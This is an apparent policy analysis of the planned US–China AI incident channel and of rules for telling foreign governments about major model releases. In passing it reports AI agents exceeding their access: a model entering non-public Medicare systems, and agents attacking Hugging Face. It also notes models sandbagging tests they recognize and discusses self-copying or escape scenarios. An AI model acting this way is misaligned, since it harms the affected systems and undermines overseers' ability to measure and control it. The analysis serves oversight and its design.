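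## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It would be the first line between the two governments dedicated to AI, but it covers only cases where something has gone wrong, and neither government has promised to announce deployments.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The plan goes back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Afterward, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Karson and Koh. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to start discussing a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors within four to eight weeks. The talks took about four months to arrange. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described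 them as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration had discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

On September 20 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that the talks did not cover American export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

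It accepted within a week, during President Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House fact sheet of September 25 announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same dialogue and channel a day later but called the subject AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave China's account briefly, without adding detail. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

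EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House used "SI" instead of "AI" for the emerging technologies that the arrangement covers. The change may only reflect Trump's dislike of the term "AI". But if American officials take the new wording to mean only the most advanced models, they may not send an alert about an older model that China would expect to hear about.

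In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has come to discussing planned deployments, but it covers how to test models, not which models are coming or when. China did not mention testing before release in its public summary of the dialogue.

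Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article reports no remarks from the interview about the incident channel. Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that included the military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to China's account of the summit, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

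### What the governments have not settled

Neither government has said publicly which incidents count, who will operate the channel or what the recipient should do after an alert. There is also no deadline for sending one. Bessent spoke of notifying "swiftly", which could mean an hour or a week, whereas the health regulations give a country 24 hours after its assessment. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no date for the channel to open.

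In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual records. If the model had entered a Chinese health database instead, American officials could not tell from the published texts whether to inform Beijing. China might regard such an intrusion as an attack, especially if it discovered the intrusion before Washington mentioned it.

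According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond.

The officials who run the channel must also be able to tell whether a message such as "the model copied itself to an outside server" describes an emergency. Bessent has led the American side, but the Treasury does not test models, and the agencies that do have no established line to their Chinese counterparts.

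### The emergency channel and the standing dialogue

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have published two designs that would fill many of these gaps. Karson and Koh developed the narrower one before the September agreement. They propose a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, with no enforceable commitments. The State Department would lead for the United States because it already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and CAISI would provide technical expertise. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead.

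The channel would carry facts about what an AI system has done. The two sides would use other channels to discuss blame, intelligence, disputes over AI policy and hostile acts by a state, so the United States would not use this one to complain that China had used AI to break into a power company.

In this design, an incident is a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is attacked or misused. The event must also endanger life or property enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Karson and Koh exclude slow problems such as model drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves, because these need sustained repair work rather than an emergency call.

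If criminals stole the weights of Claude Mythos 5 and began sharing them, the event would clearly qualify. The intrusion into the Australian statistics service probably would not, since nobody's life or property was in danger. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a site where Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish their models, so Chinese officials would have had good reason to want a call.

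Another doubtful case is an incident in which, by Bessent's account, the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent thinks the incident helped to change minds in Beijing. A leak of that kind may matter a great deal to a government without requiring an urgent, large-scale response.

The broader IAPS design is a standing dialogue. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, give it four tasks:

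- agreeing on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- regularly sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- setting up procedures for incident notification
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

They model the channel on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They infer from such precedents that talks between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry.

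The dialogue could supply the definitions that the channel needs. It also offers more room than the channel to discuss planned deployments, because officials who meet regularly to describe their national rules will eventually ask each other which models those rules have recently covered.

### Deployments that would produce no alert

Both governments could operate the emergency channel perfectly and still say nothing about any of the deployments below.

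| Deployment | Why it would produce no alert | What could lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff start using Mythos Preview, February 2026 | The company planned it | The model escapes the company's control |
| Mythos Preview opens to security partners, April 2026 | The company planned it | Someone uses the model to attack a power grid |
| Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | The company planned it | A criminal group uses a copy in a large attack |
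| OpenAI updates GPT-4o, April 2025 | The harm was spread out and OpenAI could reverse the update | An update makes agents destroy data in many companies at once |

In each case the alert would come after the damage had begun, which is a particular problem for published weights. If a criminal group attacked with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's government might know no more about the attack than the victim did, because the copy would be running on somebody else's machines. To be useful, China's message would have to come before the weights were published.

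The channel would also not cover some events that alarm other governments even though no AI system has failed. Under the IAPS definition, for example, a Chinese official would not have been entitled to an explanation of Fable 5's suspension in June.

### Three ways to add deployments

The simplest addition would be to send advance notice through the same channel. Ruhl (2024) proposed something similar in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, two years before the September agreement. He pointed out that the US–Soviet accident agreement of 1971 covered planned missile launches as well as nuclear accidents. An AI agreement could likewise require notice of major training runs and of new military systems that use AI. One office could handle these notices as well as those for commercial launches.

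Advance notices would also give that office routine messages to handle. Karson and Koh want the two sides to exchange such messages so that the channel works when they need it, and a notice that a company will publish weights on November 4 is more useful than a test call. However, an emergency message could get lost among the announcements. To reduce that risk, the sender could mark each message as planned or urgent, and the agreement could limit planned notices to a few kinds of event.

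A harder, political difficulty is that an early demand for launch dates might delay an agreement that both sides otherwise want. Karson and Koh think the channel needs a narrow scope to work, but they would design it so that the two governments could add subjects later. This suggests starting with incidents and adding published weights once the channel has been in use for a while.

Alternatively, the two governments could exchange lists of deployments at fixed intervals, perhaps at meetings of the dialogue. Lists suit internal deployment, which often has no clear starting date, but they work badly for events that other states need to prepare for. If the governments had exchanged lists of past deployments at the end of each quarter, China would have read on June 30 that Mythos Preview had opened to partners on April 7, twelve weeks earlier.

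A list of coming deployments would avoid that delay but reveal plans much sooner. A Chinese list dated September 30 would have given American officials five weeks' notice of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. They would also have learned about the product 23 days before Moonshot announced it, when the company might not yet have set the date. Many entries on such a list would be wrong by the end of the quarter.

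The governments could instead rely on voluntary public announcements by companies or officials. This requires no negotiation, and it has already worked once, when British and American testers used Moonshot's published plans to examine Kimi K3 before its weights came out. It also fits the advice of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that at an event in October he recommended "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents and including what is already public.

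Companies announce what they want customers to know. Anthropic did not announce in February that its staff had begun using Mythos Preview, and a voluntary system would not have changed that. Another government also could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened or that a company had chosen not to report it. A formal promise to give notice would at least give that government a reason to ask about a missing one.

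Open-weight releases are suited to advance notice through the channel because they have a date and the developer has usually made its plans public. For internal use, a list with few details would be more realistic. The hardest case is a model like Mythos Preview just before partners get access. A quarterly list could come too late, the company may not want to announce the model, and the US government would be reluctant to tell China about it through any channel.

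### What each side would give up

A rule that covered only published weights would require reports mainly from China. Leading American developers mostly keep their weights private, while leading Chinese ones often publish theirs, although Amazon's Ergo is an exception. Bessent complained to Axios that Chinese models are 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and come without safeguards, so people anywhere can use them. American officials would therefore gain most from this rule and have little to report in return.

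Advance notice would not require China to give up much secrecy, however. Moonshot had told the public about its plans twelve days ahead. Companies would lose some freedom, because one that wanted to publish weights on the day of its launch would have to tell officials first and then wait. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that China's proposed export controls would cover 23 AI technologies. If those controls extend to published weights, Chinese officials may soon need the planned publication date anyway.

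A rule on internal use, or on access for selected partners, would fall mainly on the United States. American officials would have to reveal the existence of capabilities that China might not have.

| Event covered | Who would report more | What the reports would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | China | Usually a date that the developer has announced |
| Public launch of a hosted model | Both | A date, some days early |
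| First access for outside partners | Probably the United States | That a strong model exists |
| Internal use | Probably the United States | How far ahead a company is |

In the most obvious bargain, China would give notice of published weights and the United States would give notice when partners first get access to a model. Each would get the warning it lacks, but the exchange would be uneven because China would mostly confirm public information while the United States would disclose secrets. American negotiators might accept it only with a short notice period and no description of what the model can do.

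This balance could shift. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from about 15% earlier in the year. Such scores can't cover models that nobody outside their developers has tested, so the real gap may be larger. If Chinese companies did catch up, though, they might have more reason to keep their best weights private, and the United States would then learn less from a rule limited to published weights.

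### Unanswered calls

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008, but China has often left American calls unanswered during crises. Karson and Koh and Ruhl describe how well these channels have worked.

| Year | Event | Use of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | US aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
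| 2001 | American and Chinese aircraft collide near Hainan Island | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | Chinese commanders fear a surprise American attack | US officers reportedly used the defense link to reassure them |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House visits Taiwan | China left the defense link dormant |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States | China left the defense link dormant |

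Most of what governments say on such lines is classified, as Ruhl notes, so successes may be missing from the public record. But an American official who had to report a runaway agent could not count on anyone in Beijing answering. The defense link is also slow, because setting up a call requires 48 hours' notice.

Karson and Koh reply that civilian agencies should run a new channel, since governments often cut military contacts to show displeasure. They add that regular use would make officials more likely to answer. The 2020 case suggests that an existing line can help when both sides fear the same misunderstanding, but it does not show that China would answer when it is angry.

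Advance notice depends less on a reply than a crisis call does. A written notice that Moonshot will publish weights in twelve days is useful even if nobody replies, and a 48-hour delay would still leave the recipient ten days to prepare. But a government angry enough to stop answering calls may also stop sending notices.

### Intelligence and bargaining

Another objection is that notices would help the recipient's spies and companies. Karson and Koh would limit alerts to technical facts about the incident, and a notice of a deployment could contain even less. This answers the objection for published weights, which anyone can soon download, but a notice about an unreleased model would still reveal its existence, which is the secret. At the October event, James Andrew Lewis, a former US negotiator with China, gave another reason for modest aims. He doubted that arms control was a suitable framework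 for AI, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

Either side could also use the notices as leverage. Karson and Koh expect American officials to worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has done with earlier arrangements. They argue that neither side will use a channel this way if both feel they need it about equally, and they see signs of that need on both sides. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos worried officials and experts in both countries, and China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

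Later events give this reply some support. The governments kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI, and when the US Commerce Department tightened those controls on November 16, the presidents still met three days later. But the incident channel was part of a package that also included tariffs and coal purchases, so either government could still link it to trade if relations got worse.

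The reply is also weaker for deployments than for incidents. Both countries would suffer if an agent got out of control, so both gain from a quick call. With deployments, the United States worries more about published Chinese weights, and China worries more about unreleased American models. Each would want notice of what the other would rather not discuss, which would encourage bargaining. If a rule covered only published weights, China would probably ask for something in return, and looser chip controls would be a likely request.

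### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

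The Paris Call includes companies directly, unlike the US–China channel. If one of OpenAI's agents broke into a French hospital's network, OpenAI would have promised to raise the alarm, so nobody would have to wait for an American agency to learn of the problem and decide whether to pass it on. In the US–China channel, each government would speak for its companies, including Google and Meta. That could slow messages, but a government can speak about its own intentions, whereas a company cannot assure Beijing that an intrusion was not an American operation.

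Neither arrangement would have given a foreign government advance notice of Mythos Preview or Kimi K3.1 Pro, because both promises cover only incidents. The companies that signed in Paris could extend theirs to planned deployments more easily than two rival governments could. Anthropic and OpenAI could tell the French and Canadian governments their launch dates without revealing anything to China. They would need to agree on which launches require notice, and Moonshot would still release its next set of weights without notice unless it or China's government made a similar promise.

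## Testing definitions of a major change on one year of releases

If Anthropic and OpenAI told the French and Canadian governments about planned launches, they would first have to decide which launches to include. Anthropic alone released at least 16 models, counted by name, in the year after November 24, 2025. Some were large advances, and others were cheaper versions of models already on sale. A useful definition of a major change would identify the large advances early, including any released under an old name.

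### Six possible rules

Each of these rules could decide when a government owes others a notice. The numbers in them are examples that negotiators could change.

1. New name: the company gives outsiders access to a model under a name it has not used before.
2. Added computation: the company trains an existing model further, using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A model trained from scratch always counts.
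3. Previous version: the new model scores more than T points above the best model the company had released before.
4. Last notified version: the new model scores more than T points above the last model that other governments received a notice about.
5. IAPS decision tree: the company answers three questions about the risk of a model in internal use.
6. Calendar: the government reports every three months on all models that its companies have put into use, whatever has changed.

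The one-third share comes from the European Commission's test for companies that alter someone else's model. Here it would also apply to the original developer.

### Why the reference point matters

Suppose T is 5 and a company improves its model eight times, by 2 points each time.

| Update | Total gain | Gain over previous version | Gain over last notified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
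| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 6, notice |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, notice |
| 7 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | 4 |

The previous-version rule would give other governments no notice, although the model ends up 16 points stronger. The last-notified rule would give them notice at the third and sixth updates, each time with the model 6 points above the version they knew about.

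More generally, if every update adds g points and g is no larger than T, the previous-version rule never requires a notice. The last-notified rule requires a notice every n updates, where n is the smallest whole number that makes n × g greater than T.

The added-computation rule has the same flaw if it is applied to each round of training separately. A company could train a model further in three rounds, each using 20% of the original computation. No round would exceed the threshold of one third, but together they would add 60%.

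### The three questions in the IAPS tree

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) designed the decision tree in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* for companies that report to their own regulators. The tree covers unreleased models and released models that staff use with greater abilities, wider access or fewer filters.

The company first asks whether the system poses a higher risk than anything it has released to the public. The risk could be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misbehavior harder to rule out, for example if the model no longer reasons in a human language. A single new tool, a repaired bug or an edit to the model's instructions is not enough by itself. If the risk is not higher, the company only has to meet any basic reporting duties it already has.

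If the answer is yes, the company asks whether its earlier safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Delaney and colleagues base it on means (whether the model could do serious harm and hide it), motive (whether it would be inclined to) and opportunity (whether access rules and monitoring would let it). If the risk from any of these has risen, the company must send an updated safety case within 14 days. The update covers everything if the old argument has largely failed, or only the factors that changed if it has partly failed. The company should also write a new safety case after a serious unforeseen incident, or if it has no earlier one.

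If the safety case still holds but three months have passed since the company's last report, it reports again, even if the new report is much like the old one. This catches many small changes that together make a system riskier.

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. It was more capable than any model the company had released, and its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws also raised the risk from means. If Anthropic had recognized this on the first day, its report would have been due by March 10, four weeks before the company announced the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released on February 17, was probably outside the tree because Anthropic had launched the stronger Opus 4.6 twelve days earlier.

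The tree would handle public launches badly. Once a company releases a model, that model is no longer riskier than anything the company has released, so the answer to the first question becomes "no" just when the public gets access. States that adopted the tree would need a separate rule for launches and for published weights.

They would also have to shorten the reports. A regulator needs the full safety case, and Delaney and colleagues want information on insider threats kept in a confidential annex because it could help a malicious employee. Another government could receive one sentence confirming that a company under the sender's jurisdiction had to replace a safety case in the past two weeks. As with the four questions about disease outbreaks, the sender could dishonestly answer "no" and would be hard to catch.

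### The index and the choice of T

The two score-based rules need a score that can be compared across many models. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

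1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast the score rises from there. Epoch AI estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the results of every model on every benchmark.

Five points is a reasonable starting value for T. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. Epoch AI has found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024. A company that matches that pace would gain 5 points about every four months, so the last-notified rule should produce about three notices a year.

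### Anthropic's releases under the score rules

The table starts with Claude Opus 4.5 as the version other governments already know about, and leaves out the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models. The scores up to July come from Epoch AI. The score for Fable 5.1 comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the score for Fable 5.2 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

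| Date | Model | Score | Above best earlier release | Above last notified version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 24, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Start | Start |
| Feb. 5, 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 5.0, notice | 5.0, notice |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | No public score | Unknown | Unknown |
| April 16 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| May 28 | Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 4.8 | 7.5, notice |
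| July 24 | Opus 5 | 161.6 | Below it | Below it |
| Sept. 1 | Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 167–169 (estimate) | 3–5 | 4.5–6.5, perhaps a notice |
| Nov. 9 | Fable 5.2 | 174 | 5–7, notice | At least 5, notice |

The estimate for Opus 5.5 is based on a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a score of 169 and a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, which suggests that the two were close in capability.

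The US government forced Fable 5 off the market three days after launch. Under the previous-version rule, other governments would have received no notice of it, because it was 4.75 points above Opus 4.8 and the limit was 5. The last-notified rule would have covered it comfortably, because that rule also counts the small gains of Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

OpenAI's record is even closer to the example of eight small updates. Its main models, leaving aside the Pro and coding versions, scored 149.6 (GPT-5.1, in November 2025), 153.3 (GPT-5.2), 156.5 (GPT-5.4), 158.7 (GPT-5.5) and 161.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3, the day Ruberry (2026) reported its launch in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, and Lee scored it at 166. Scores rose about 16 points in ten months, but no single step exceeded 5. The previous-version rule would have required no notices,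 and the last-notified rule would have required two, for GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra.

The number of notices also depends on T. The last-notified rule would have produced five notices for Anthropic with T at 2, and two with T at 10, for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Those may be the two public launches that a foreign government would most have wanted to know about, but negotiators could not have known in 2025 that 10 would work so well.

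### Results for all six rules

The last column of this table shows how long other governments would have waited to learn that Anthropic had a model at the level of Mythos Preview. The wait starts on February 24, the first day of staff use.

| Rule | Notices in the year | What it would have missed | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | At least 16 | Changes under an old name | 42 |
| Added computation | Unknown | Looser safeguards and new tools | Unknown |
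| Previous version, T = 5 | Probably 2 | Mythos Preview and Fable 5 | 258 |
| Last notified version, T = 5 | 3 or 4 | Mythos Preview | 105 |
| IAPS tree | At least 4 | Public launches | 14 |
| Calendar | 4 | Little, but reports come late | 35 |

The new-name rule would have required a notice about every three weeks. Several notices would have concerned pairs such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Others would have concerned small, cheap models that a foreign ministry has little reason to read about. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describe Haiku 5.5, the successor to Haiku 4.5, as a model for high-volume tasks where cost matters.

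The count for the IAPS tree is a minimum. If Anthropic had reported on November 24, 2025, it would have had to file a quarterly report on February 24, the urgent report on Mythos Preview by March 10, and further quarterly reports in June and September. Each additional model that undermined the safety case would have added a report and restarted the three-month interval.

Quarterly reports at the end of December, March, June and September would have covered every launch except those in the final quarter, but up to 84 days after the launch. The wait for Mythos Preview would have been 35 days only if the reports covered internal use. If they covered only models that outsiders could use, other governments would have learned of it on June 30, 126 days after the staff did.

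These figures show when a notice would have become due at the latest. A government could send one earlier, but that would be difficult because Epoch AI needs at least four benchmark results to score a model. Companies would have to run the benchmarks before launch or let an outside tester do so. This is feasible, since Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5.1 before its release.

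### What public records cannot settle

Internal versions are the largest gap in what outsiders know. They know that staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24 only because Anthropic later published the date. They cannot estimate that date for other models by subtracting six weeks from the launch date. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch, whereas METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks. A company may also run dozens of short-lived variants that never get a public name.

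Release dates and scores also don't show how much computation went into each version, so the added-computation rule could have required anything from no notices to one for almost every release. Only the companies, and any government they report to, could say how many.

The public index also has no score for Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, an entry in an unofficial guide to the model's system card, reports that the institute tested the model before release and that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, whose scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses OpenAI's own version in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A notice rule would have to specify whose version counts, because if each company used its own, a 5-point gain at one might not equal the same gain at the other.

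When a developer changes a model but keeps its name, the change leaves little record. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a calmer tone and clearer answers, without changing its name (OpenAI, 2026). Although the company announced this update, the index has no separate entry for it or for Anthropic's loosening of Fable 5's biology filters.

### Errors in the scores

Opus 4.6 exceeded the limit by one hundredth of a point, and Fable 5 fell short of it by a quarter of a point. The index is much less precise than these margins. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which is wider than T.

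Scores can also change after a launch, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when Lee compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 162. By November, Astra had 169. If Sol stayed near 162, the gain grew from 4 points to about 7, and a launch that needed no notice in September would have needed one in November. Epoch AI had also adopted a new statistical method by then, but according to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved scores by only about 1 point on average.

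The new method gives the probability that one model is better than another. Negotiators could use it to require notice when a gain of more than 5 points is more likely than not. They should also specify the date of the calculation, so that nobody owes a notice retroactively.

### Choosing the test

A company or government that wanted to avoid giving notice could look for a test on which the new model had gained little. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult but whose scores rise at different rates as models become more capable. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score rises from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, which tests models on machine-learning tasks. A rule that required notice for a gain of 15 percentage points would cover this model if the test were ARC-AGI but not if it were WeirdML.

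Whole indexes can also give different results. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Epoch's index rose by about 1.5 points, while Artificial Analysis's rose by 4, from 62 to 66. The two indexes use different scales, but they also rank the models in different orders. Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index and lower on Epoch's. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra performed similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index but made significant gains on a separate index for coding agents.

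A general index may also miss the skill that worries other states. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 does not lead Epoch AI's general index. But in an isolated test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out the attacks. A rule based only on new records in general capability would not have covered this model. Epoch also calculates a separate hacking index, which would be a better basis for a notice about cyber risk.

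Tests also become less able to distinguish between models as the models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. No later model can exceed 100%, so a trigger based on a higher ExploitBench score would never require another notice from OpenAI. The formula behind Epoch's index predicts a score of about 98% on the ARC-AGI benchmark above for a model with 164 points, and nearly 100% for one with 174. The 10-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 would therefore raise the score by less than 2 percentage points.

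An index avoids some of this by adding harder benchmarks, but somebody has to keep making them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also distort the results by deliberately doing badly on tests they recognize.

Companies' own risk levels could replace scores, but models can reach the top of those scales too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity. That is OpenAI's top level, so a rule based on moving up a level could not detect further progress in hacking. It could still detect progress in AI self-improvement, where Astra is rated "High" and Sol is lower.

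### Relabeling, safeguards and too many notices

A company can control names more easily than anything else. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a score of 149.2 and a new version in August with 155.2. The names differ only by the date "0813" at the end. If a dated version doesn't count as a new name, that gain of about 6 points would have gone unreported. Conversely, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a new name in November 2025, although it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

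Under the previous-version rule, a company could avoid giving notice of a large improvement by releasing it in small steps, much as Russia divided its activities around Zapad 2017. The last-notified rule prevents this, but a company could get around it by volunteering a notice. Suppose the last required notice concerned a model at 150 points, and the company then volunteers a notice about a harmless update at 154. It could launch a model at 158.9 without notice because that model is only 4.9 points above the update, although it is 8.9 points above the last model that required notice. Negotiators could close this gap by specifying that only required notices reset the comparison.

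A change in safeguards would not trigger any of the score rules. The public index scores Fable 5 but not the less restricted Mythos 5. Fable's filters redirect some requests to older models, so its score partly reflects their answers. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, those models produced about 4% of the output. If Anthropic removed the filters, the score might rise slightly, but the danger would increase far more.

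GPT-4o's April 2025 update would not have counted as a major change under the new-name rule, and very probably not under either score rule, because the flattery it introduced had little to do with capability. The IAPS tree applies to internal use, so it would not have covered the update either. At best, governments would have read about the update in the next quarterly report.

A broad rule creates the opposite problem: too many notices. Epoch AI lists 58 models released between January 1 and August 13, 2026, only four of which set a new record on the index. If all the countries involved had used the new-name rule, an official would have received 58 messages to find those four, and would probably have stopped reading them carefully within a few months. Moving most of the entries into a quarterly list would help, but only if the agreement also specified which releases required immediate notice.

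### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. A company that significantly changes a device normally needs a new review, and this discourages frequent improvements. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

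In its plan, a company describes the specific changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

For example, a company might make software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the company retrain the software every year on scans from more hospitals and release each new version that finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. If the company wants the software to look for tumors as well, it needs a new review, because this would be a new use.

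A government could send other governments such a plan with its first notice about a model. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it might have told them to expect a new version every two or three months, with filters at least as strict and a score below 85% on an agreed hacking test. It would send another notice only if Anthropic was about to break those limits. Version 5.2 would have broken them in November, when Mythos scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering software flaws. A similar plan for Fable 5 would have required notice of the looser biology filters.

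This would sharply reduce the number of messages, and the company would have to commit before it knew which changes it might prefer to keep quiet. But the FDA can examine the evidence and reject a plan, whereas a foreign government could only complain that the limits were too generous. A medical device also has a narrow purpose, while nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, so the plan would have to focus on safeguards and a few dangerous skills. It would also give rivals an outline of the company's product plans, which is a reason to keep it short.

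### Identification numbers for vehicle software

Cars receive software updates long after a government has approved them for sale. UN Regulation 156, which a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted in June 2020, sets out what manufacturers must do when they update that software.

Under the regulation, an approval authority inspects how a manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate valid for at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must check whether the update affects anything the vehicle's approval depends on. For example, it checks whether earlier test results still apply and whether the update adds a function the vehicle didn't have when the authority approved it. If the approval no longer covers the updated vehicle, the manufacturer must go back to the authority.

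The regulation also provides for software identification numbers. A car can have a separate number for each set of rules that its software affects, such as those on steering. The steering number changes when an update alters the steering enough to require a new or extended approval, but not when an update affects only the music player. Inspectors can read the numbers from the car through a standard connection and compare them with the records.

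Regulation 156 already provides for notice between states. When an authority grants, extends or refuses an approval, it sends a standard form to the other countries that apply the regulation. Those countries generally accept each other's approvals, so they have a practical reason to read the form. The United States and China do not apply the regulation because they have their own systems for vehicles.

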